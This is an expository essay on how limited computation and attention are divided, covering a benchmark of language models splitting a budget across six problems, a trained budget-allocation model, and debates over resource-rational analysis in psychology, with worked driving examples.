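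People seem to narrow a large set of options to between two and five. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote argue that this doesn't necessarily mean people can't handle more. But a person with a strict limit on attention would also consider only a few options, so the number alone doesn't show whether people could handle more. A better test would give people more time or clearer information and check whether the number of options they sample rises at the predicted rate. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote describe this as untested. Their result applies only when the options look alike at the start. Someone who already likes one director, for example, should look at fewer films.

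### Six problems for a language model

Language models increasingly have to divide computation among tasks, for example when one user runs several coding agents at once. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this themselves. Each model received sets of six problems to solve within one budget. Every set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order, and there were 50 sets each in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles.

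Models worked either without tools, on a budget of tokens, or with tools, on a budget of actions such as running a program. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such a set when it had no limit.

Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. Giving each of six problems one of these levels, or skipping it, allows 46,656 possible divisions. For each set, they used the results to pick, in hindsight, the division with the most expected correct answers that stayed within the total budget.

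This *hindsight division* did better than the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of six models, three subjects, two budgets and two ways of working. It tied with Claude Opus 4.8 in the other, on mathematics with tools and the tighter budget. The table gives the results without tools, as the average number of correct answers out of six over the three subjects.

| Model | 20% budget: model's own division | 20% budget: hindsight | 80% budget: model's own division | 80% budget: hindsight |
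|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 3.30 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 4.20 |

The average shortfall is 1.16 correct answers. The longer prompt does not seem to be the main reason. When two of the models were given all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than when they were given that problem alone.

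### What hindsight adds

The shortfall doesn't measure how many answers the models lost by dividing badly. The hindsight division is based on how often each model solves each problem at each level, which is information no model had during the test. It also uses no tokens to work out the split, whereas a model without tools has to use some of its tokens to look over the problems and decide what to do.

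Luck also raises the hindsight score. Suppose a model solves each of six problems half the time at any budget level, so it averages three correct answers however it divides its budget. With only five runs at each level, some levels will look better than others by chance. Picking the better-looking of the two lowest levels for each problem gives an apparent success rate of 62%, so the hindsight division would score at least 3.7 on the larger budget. The model would appear to fall short by 0.7 without having made any mistake. This is an extreme case, since luck makes no difference on problems that a model always or never solves, but it shows that the comparison is biased towards the hindsight division. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the sampling error and describe the gap as a diagnostic, not a guaranteed improvement.

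The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the method, so the calculation must have differed from it in some way. The lowest level is 5% of a model's normal use on a whole set, so the smaller budget should be enough for at most four problems. Yet three of the hindsight scores without tools on that budget are above 4, the highest being 4.30.

Hindsight also affects the comparison with equal shares. On the larger budget without tools, equal shares scored higher than the models' own divisions for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its main text, which names them. Wang and colleagues calculated the equal-share scores from 25 separate runs of each problem, rather than by running the models with equal shares. They counted a problem as solved if any of those runs had found the right answer with no more than a sixth of the budget.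 If a model had a 10% chance of doing this on each run, it would get credit for the problem 93% of the time. On the smaller budget, an equal share could be too small to be useful, as it was for GPT-5.5 on the abstract puzzles, where a sixth of the budget was six tokens.

The effect of problem order is stronger evidence that the models divided their budgets badly, because it can be judged without hindsight. The order was random, so a model that divided its budget by what each problem was worth would do about as well on the last problem as on the first. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem with both budgets. With the smaller budget, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, depending on the model, while an even share would be 17%.

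With tools, a model can change its plan as it works. Four of the six models substantially changed strategy in response to new evidence in 39% to 63% of their attempts, and the other two never did. On the smaller budget, the most common failure for four models was spending the budget on other problems. On the larger budget, the most common failure for four models was stopping partway through a problem they had solved when it was alone. Ten people read the 18,000 test records to produce these figures and classify the failures, but only one person read each record, so there is no check on how far the readers would have agreed.

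The results with tools on the smaller budget show less about how models divide a budget than the other results do, because in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, the budget was only one or two actions for all six problems.

### Rules from outside and rules from training

Wang and colleagues also gave three of the models two simple scheduling rules. The first required the model to try every problem once before using a second action on any. The second added a limit on rechecking an unchanged answer. When the models had tools and the smaller budget, at least one of the rules beat the model's own way of dividing the budget in six of the nine combinations of model and subject.

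In programming, both rules helped all three models. The first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10, but it lowered Hy-3's score on the abstract puzzles from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that trying every problem helps in programming because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is likely to succeed. Budget size may be another reason, since these models had seven or eight actions for six programming problems, enough to try them all, but only two or three actions in the other subjects.

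A designer can also divide the budget outside the model. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* does this with a separate estimate of each task's value and a common price per token. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to divide its own budget. The model first learns to predict how much computation each problem will need, then uses reinforcement learning to get better at dividing the budget across a whole set of problems.

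Before training, the model used most of its tokens on the earlier problems, as the models in Wang and colleagues' tests tended to do. After training, it saved more for the later ones, and its predictions matched the actual level of computation 87–92% of the time. It also did better than other versions of the same model on multiple-choice questions and programming, with both 512 and 256 tokens.

Predicting how much computation each problem would need helped most when the budget shrank. With 512 tokens, a tighter limit than any used in its training, the model scored 0.17 higher on medium sets and 0.25 higher on hard ones than a version trained without labels for the computation needed. With 1,024 tokens, a budget it had trained on, it scored 0.08 lower on medium sets and 0.07 lower on hard ones. A model that always works with the same budget may therefore do as well with learned habits alone.

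## Explaining one mental process at a time

People also have habits of thought that seem to save time or effort, and psychologists want to know which mechanisms produce them. Behaviour alone rarely identifies the mechanism, because many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose in *Resource-rational analysis* to narrow the search by assuming that the mind makes good use of its limited resources. The theorist works out which mechanism would be best for a task and then checks whether people behave as if they have it.

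Theorists usually explain one mental process at a time, which looks risky. When the pedestrian approached the kerb, the driver's best share for watching the cyclist fell from 8 units to 4.4, although nothing about the cyclist had changed. A psychologist who studied only how people watch cyclists could not explain the drop.

### Five steps and a first guess

*Resource-rational analysis* has five steps:

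1. Describe the task as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Propose which mental operations people could use to approximate that solution, what the operations cost, and how much a better approximation is worth.
3. Find the procedure that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the task or the mind and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

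One application is to *anchoring*, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. In the resource-rational model, a person starts from an initial guess and considers a series of adjustments, accepting some and rejecting others. With enough adjustments, the estimate would settle on what the person's knowledge supports. But each adjustment takes time, so it can be best to stop early, while the estimate is still close to the first guess. Before this model, psychologists often took anchoring as a sign that people think too little.

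In a simplified version, a passenger asks how long the drive home will take. The driver's first guess is 20 minutes, but everything the driver knows points to 52. Each adjustment closes half of the remaining gap, and each minute of error takes away 1 point. The first adjustment therefore gains 16 points, the second 8, the third 4 and the fourth 2. If making an adjustment takes away 3 points, the driver should make three and answer "48 minutes".

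| Cost per adjustment | Best number of adjustments | Answer in minutes | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 44 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 36 | 16 |

Every answer in the table is too close to the first guess, even though the driver stops thinking about the passenger's question at the right time in each case. The size of the bias depends on how much the driver loses by continuing to think, which may have little to do with estimating. Thinking about the question takes attention away from the road in heavy traffic, but from almost nothing when the car is parked.

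### From a whole life to one decision

Lieder and Griffiths start from a definition that covers the whole agent. Their Equation 2 is, in simplified notation,

m* = argmax E[u(l_T)], over all minds m that the person's brain could have,

where l_T is everything the person experiences up to the end of their life at time T, and u is how good that life is. This is bounded optimality with a brain in place of a computer.

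Nobody can solve this for a whole life, so Equation 3 deals with a single decision:

h* = argmax {E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]}, over all heuristics h that the brain can execute.

A heuristic here is any procedure for reaching a judgement or decision. It takes time t_h and uses or blocks resources ρ, and λ is the opportunity cost of one unit of those resources for one unit of time. Lieder and Griffiths get from Equation 2 to Equation 3 by assuming that a life divides into a sequence of episodes and that resources used in one episode are unavailable for later ones.

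In a commentary published with the article, Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes write that Equation 3 does not build on Equation 2. They argue that bounded optimality needs no separate penalty for computation, because slow or wasteful thinking already leads to worse results in the world. Unlike Equation 2, Equation 3 also lets utility depend on the agent's internal state, for example through mental effort. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths say that Equation 3 follows mathematically from Equation 2. The two look different only because Equation 2 measures utility over the agent's whole life, while Equation 3 measures it for a single decision, which leaves the agent in a state that affects later decisions.

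We can check the step directly. Suppose the value of a life is the sum of the values of its episodes. Let W(h) be the most value the agent can expect from the rest of its life after using heuristic h now. Let W₀ be the most it could expect if the present episode used no resources and changed nothing. The best heuristic maximises u(result) + W(h). Since W₀ is the same for every heuristic, this is equivalent to maximising

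u(result) − [W₀ − W(h)].

This is Equation 3 if the cost equals the part in square brackets. So the step is valid, but the cost has to include every later effect of the present decision. To calculate it exactly, the theorist needs the value of the best possible remaining life, which is Equation 2 with one episode removed. Equation 3 saves work only if the theorist replaces the exact cost with something simpler, such as λ × ρ × t_h with a fixed λ.

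Counting only the attention used today can favor the wrong choice. Suppose a driver can find a turn by asking a passenger, which takes one unit of attention, or by working it out, which takes three. Each unit is worth 2 elsewhere, so asking gives up 2 today and working it out gives up 6. But a driver who works out the turn will remember it. With five more trips to come, the best plan after asking today is to work out the turn on the next trip, which brings the total to 8. Working it out today is better because the total stays at 6.

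Lieder and Griffiths would count the remembered turn as part of the result instead of as a saving. That works just as well, but the value of remembering the turn still depends on how many trips remain, which we wouldn't learn from studying today's decision.

Dividing a life into episodes separates today's junction from tomorrow's, but it doesn't separate the processes within an episode. The driver watches the cyclist and recalls the turn in the same second. Equation 3 can apply to recall alone only if its cost term includes how much worse the driver watches during that second, as well as the memory the heuristic takes up, which another rule could have used. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a different heuristic for every situation would use far too many resources, partly because the person would have to choose among them.

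### Haas and Klein's objection

The philosophers Julia Haas and Colin Klein call the method *atomistic* because it explains a mental process as the best use of resources for its own task. A *holistic* analysis would explain the process as part of the best use of resources for the whole mind. Spelled out, the argument of Haas and Klein is roughly this:

1. Resource-rational analysis starts with one process and finds the best trade-off between its use of resources and its other aims.
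2. Processes compete for shared resources while people perform tasks, while they develop, and over evolution.
3. How much of a shared resource a process should use therefore depends on its competitors.
4. An analysis of one process can't determine this, so it has to leave some quantity open, such as a cost or a capacity.
5. If the theorist can choose that quantity freely, many mechanisms will again fit the same behaviour, which is the problem that the method was meant to solve.

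Doing mental arithmetic while remembering a number is difficult because the two processes compete during the task. As an example from development, Haas and Klein describe a child who speaks Spanish at school and English at home. The two languages use overlapping brain circuits, and the child has to change how they switch between them as they become more fluent and meet new situations. The best arrangement for one stage or situation therefore depends on the others.

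What can evolve depends on what already exists. For example, people may decide when to exert mental control by using a much older algorithm for learning from rewards. A theorist who looked for the best algorithm for control alone might find one that evolution could not have reached. *The Roots of Rationality* also considers how adaptive processes such as cultural and genetic evolution interact.

When a quantity is left open, the driver's estimate may not identify the mechanism. An answer of 48 minutes fits either three adjustments that each halve the remaining gap and each cost between 2 and 4, or one large adjustment that closes seven-eighths of the gap and costs between 3.5 and 28. The driver's response time might help distinguish these, but only if the theorist knows roughly how long each kind of adjustment takes.

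Still, I think the last step of the argument is weaker than the others. A model with one open quantity can't fit everything. If each minute of error becomes twice as bad and the cost stays the same, a driver who halves the gap each time should make exactly one more adjustment, whatever the cost (unless it is so high that the driver still makes none). A driver who makes three more would contradict the model. Haas and Klein claim only that underdetermination can return in a modified form. It becomes a serious problem if the theorist can choose a new cost for each situation.

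### Parts and resources

Klein (2018), in *Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions*, explains why competition is easy to miss when we study one process. A car can overheat because its thermostat is stuck or because its coolant has leaked. The thermostat is a *part* and the coolant is a *resource*. Klein describes several typical differences:

| | Part | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same item last throughout? | Yes: the thermostat stays in place | Often not: the engine burns its petrol |
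| Does it matter which item it is? | Yes: each part has its own job | No: one litre is as good as another |
| What does it interact with? | A few other components | Many different components |
| Does its material matter? | Often not, if it does the job | Usually: a petrol engine needs petrol |

The classification depends on what we are trying to explain. A processor core is a part when we explain how one computer works, but one of many interchangeable units when we explain a network of thousands of computers.

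Klein's main biological example is glycogen, a fuel that some brain cells store. Forming long-term memories uses up glycogen, and experimenters can cause amnesia by depleting it. Glycogen has no special role in memory, but a theory that left it out couldn't explain why memory gets worse as the supply runs low. Other processes use the same fuel, so the cause of a shortage may have nothing to do with memory.

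The same thing happens when an irrigation system and a hydroelectric generator draw on one river. A complete account of the generator won't explain a power cut caused by farmers growing more cotton. Klein concludes that we can still explain each system separately, as long as we recognise that they use the same river.

This suggests a modest form of holistic analysis. As in the example of pricing the driver's time, a psychologist explaining recall may need to know only how much of the resource competing processes would use, not how those processes work, at least when the resource is divisible.

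A shortage of a shared resource can also look like the loss of a separate process. Suppose a patient with brain damage can spell regular words but not irregular ones. The damage may have destroyed a process used only for irregular words, but Klein cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's alternative, that irregular words may need more of a common resource. If regular words need 2 units of working memory and irregular words need 5, damage that leaves 3 units will produce this pattern. A second patient who can spell irregular words but not regular ones would count against Shallice's explanation, because a shortage should affect the harder task first. A psychologist who studies only irregular words can't make this comparison.

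Reading aloud and taking dictation share representations of spelling. Klein also counts these as a resource, although, unlike litres of petrol, they aren't interchangeable units.

### Start with one process, or with the whole mind?

In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) welcomed the proposal for a holistic version and cited as early examples three papers that Musslick, Segev and colleagues wrote between 2016 and 2018. All three are about multitasking, and two examine its trade-off with the efficiency of learning, as in the network account of interference. So they cover competition during tasks and during learning, but not over the course of evolution.

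Lieder and Griffiths also defend starting with one process. They think it is useful at first to treat a subsystem as if it were independent and had its own function, because complex systems are hard to understand. They suggest this may be why researchers have mostly applied the method to subsystems that earlier psychologists had already isolated. Haas and Klein agree that the atomistic method is a useful start, so the dispute is mainly about how much it can establish.

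A weakness of this defence is that experimenters often isolate a process by giving people nothing else to do. This makes the process easier to study but removes the other processes that share its budget in everyday life. In an experiment on watching alone, the driver would spend all ten units of computation on watching the cyclist, which is more than a driver with other tasks can spare.

Two other commentaries propose starting from something larger than a single mental process. Jordan Theriault and colleagues argue that the brain's main function is to regulate the body's resources, and that mental processes such as memory and attention serve this function. During intense effort, for example, more blood goes to the heart, lungs and muscles and less to the liver and kidneys. They suggest comparing mental processes by a common measure, ideally a physical one such as the energy neurons use.

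A common measure such as energy would help, but it wouldn't show what the agent gives up by using that energy. Watching and recall could use the same amount of energy but compete mainly for time, and the value of energy or time depends on what else the agent could use it for. Lieder and Griffiths agree that a complete theory of any part of the mind must include the whole organism and its environment, but they still think it makes sense to start smaller.

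The psychologist Cvetomir Dimov recommends *cognitive architectures*, which are computer models of the whole mind that use the same components for many tasks. He follows an argument by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, that every experiment measures the combined effect of several processes, so uncertainty about memory, for example, makes it harder to draw conclusions about attention. A model that must account for many tasks at once can gradually reduce the uncertainty about all these processes.

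Dimov considers ACT-R the most developed architecture. It combines memory, perception and movement, and researchers have used it to model hundreds of tasks, but it has no theory of emotion or touch. Lieder and Griffiths agree that architectures are a useful source of assumptions, but they think the mind may have limits that these models don't yet capture. One clear advantage of architectures is that if the same memory component has to work in hundreds of tasks, a theorist has less freedom to assume it uses a convenient amount of computation in one of them.

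### How much freedom do theorists have?

Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out that models called "resource-rational" differ a great deal. Some penalize the information in a mental representation, some the intensity of observation or calculation, and some neural activity. Some set a fixed limit on a resource, while others let people use more of it for a larger penalty.

These differences may not show until circumstances change. The driver's split of 8 and 2 fits a fixed budget of ten units and a fixed penalty of 2.12 per unit equally well, so someone who had seen only that split couldn't tell what the driver would do if both tasks became twice as valuable. The driver would still use 8 and 2 under the fixed budget, but would use 32 and 8 under the fixed penalty.

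The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev worries that researchers can keep revising the assumed limits until a model fits. For most laboratory tasks, he writes, it isn't very hard to find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them. They might be making the best decisions from distorted impressions of the probabilities, or poor decisions from more accurate ones. Rahnev still thinks resource-rational analysis is useful, as long as researchers don't treat its success as proof that people are rational.

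Lieder and Griffiths accept this. They say they assume optimality to find mechanisms, not to show that people are rational. They reject the charge that theorists can assume whatever limits they like, because the method requires theorists to test the limits they assume or give evidence for them. But they agree that identifying those limits is a critical bottleneck, since poor performance may come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both.

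Theorists are also free to choose the environment in which a process counts as optimal. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that human memory is plainly not optimal, since parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths reply that memory may be adapted to problems that mattered during evolution, such as navigation and dealing with other people, even if this makes it worse at tasks such as memorising a ten-digit number. They add that the mechanism that works best on average can still fail sometimes. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to say which failures of memory would count against the theory.

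### Testing a cost in a new task

A cost fitted to one task is more convincing if it also predicts behaviour in another. Suppose two theorists explain the driver's answer of 48 minutes. One thinks each adjustment costs between 2 and 4 and the driver stops at the best point. The other thinks each adjustment costs between 1 and 2 but the driver always stops one step too early. Both explanations predict three adjustments, so this answer alone can't distinguish them.

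The theorists could test their theories by giving the driver a different task in which each step takes the same resources and successive steps gain 10, 8, 6, 4.5 and 1. The first theorist predicts four steps and the second predicts three. But the test is fair only if the opportunity cost stays the same. If the first task took place in traffic and the second in a parked car, the opportunity cost of each step might fall below 1. Five steps would then be best, so a driver who always stops one step too early would take four, as the first theorist predicted.

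Rahnev argued that strong claims about rationality need models with no free parameters, in which the researcher has specified each person's limits in advance. In 2020 he reported that very few papers had fitted such models.

Much of the evidence for the method comes from tests within one kind of task. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) found that its model predicted how people plan more accurately than earlier models did. In a second experiment, the model also captured how people's strategies change with the structure of the environment. This is better evidence than a good fit in a single environment, but both experiments tested planning, so they don't show whether the same penalty for computation would apply to memory or perception.

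Lieder and Griffiths also report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although people agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. These figures are compatible because choices near the best one are often almost as good. Suppose each adjustment adds 3 to a driver's loss. A driver who makes three adjustments loses 13, 4 from error and 9 from effort. A driver who makes two or four loses 14, and one who makes none loses 32. Being off by one therefore still gives the driver 18 of the possible 19 points of improvement, or 95%. A high score is thus only weak evidence that people stop at the right point, or that the theorist has assigned the right loss to each adjustment.

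People may also be learning while a researcher measures their costs. He, Jain and Lieder (2021) found in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* that people learn when to stop planning and move on to the next decision. This supports the idea that experience helps people find good procedures. But a cost fitted to someone's first few decisions may partly reflect inexperience and might not predict what they do later.

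Some studies find that people consistently depart from the best trade-off. In simple perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than would earn them the most reward per unit of time. A theorist could make this look optimal by adding a dislike of errors to the model. That would be a useful discovery if the same strength of dislike predicted people's caution in other tasks, but not if every task needed a different strength.

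Sometimes the theorist can calculate what a person loses by thinking longer, instead of fitting it to data. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to pick each about as often as it pays off, instead of always picking the better one. Vul and colleagues explained this in 2014 by asking how many mental simulations a person should run before each choice to earn the most in total. Lieder and Griffiths report that a single simulation is best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating.

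For example, suppose one option wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and each simulation favours the better option 70% of the time. A person who follows one simulation wins 58% of the time, and a person who follows the majority of three wins 61%. If each simulation takes 1 unit of time and acting takes 3, one simulation per choice produces 14.5 wins per 100 units, and three produce 10.2. If acting takes 100 units, three simulations are slightly better, with 0.60 wins per 100 units against 0.57 for one.

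In this model, the opportunity cost of a simulation is the value of the other choices the person could have made in the same time. The model includes those choices, so the theorist doesn't need to estimate separately what time is worth. The model is still incomplete if the person is also doing something else.

### When one process is enough

The atomistic method is safest when the model includes every important use of the resource, as in Vul and colleagues' case. Otherwise, it needs an outside estimate of the resource's marginal value in other uses, which is reliable only if the task uses a small part of the budget and that value is stable. The task also must not share structure with other tasks in a way that causes interference.

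A task can use little attention on each occasion but a lot in total. Suppose the driver has 100 units of attention for a day with 20 junctions. Recall yields 4√x from x units at each junction, and the rest of the day's tasks yield 17.9√y from y units. The driver now uses one unit per junction, which leaves 80 for the other tasks. At that level, one unit more or less changes their yield by about 1, so four units would be best at any single junction. Going from one unit to four there would increase recall's yield by 4 and reduce the other tasks' yield by about 3.

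But a heuristic applies to every junction. If the driver spends four units on each, only 20 are left for everything else, and the total value is 240, the same as before. The best rule gives each junction 2.5 units and raises the total to 253. The theorist should therefore compare the budget with the computation spent across every use of the heuristic, not on a single decision.

A theorist makes a different error by treating the value of attention as fixed when it varies. Suppose that x units of attention spent on recall yield 6√x, and that attention is worth 1 per unit to other processes at quiet junctions and 4 at busy ones. The driver should spend 9 units on recall at quiet junctions and about 0.6 at busy ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a theorist who uses the average value of 2.5 will predict 1.4 units everywhere. After subtracting the value of the attention used, a driver who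 followed that prediction would gain an average of 3.6 per junction, while one who adapted to each kind would gain 5.6.

Even a correct and stable value for each unit of the shared budget doesn't account for interference between processes. A psychologist who studied only recall could know exactly what the driver's time was worth and still wrongly predict that the driver would picture the junction, because they would overlook that picturing it makes cyclists harder to notice.
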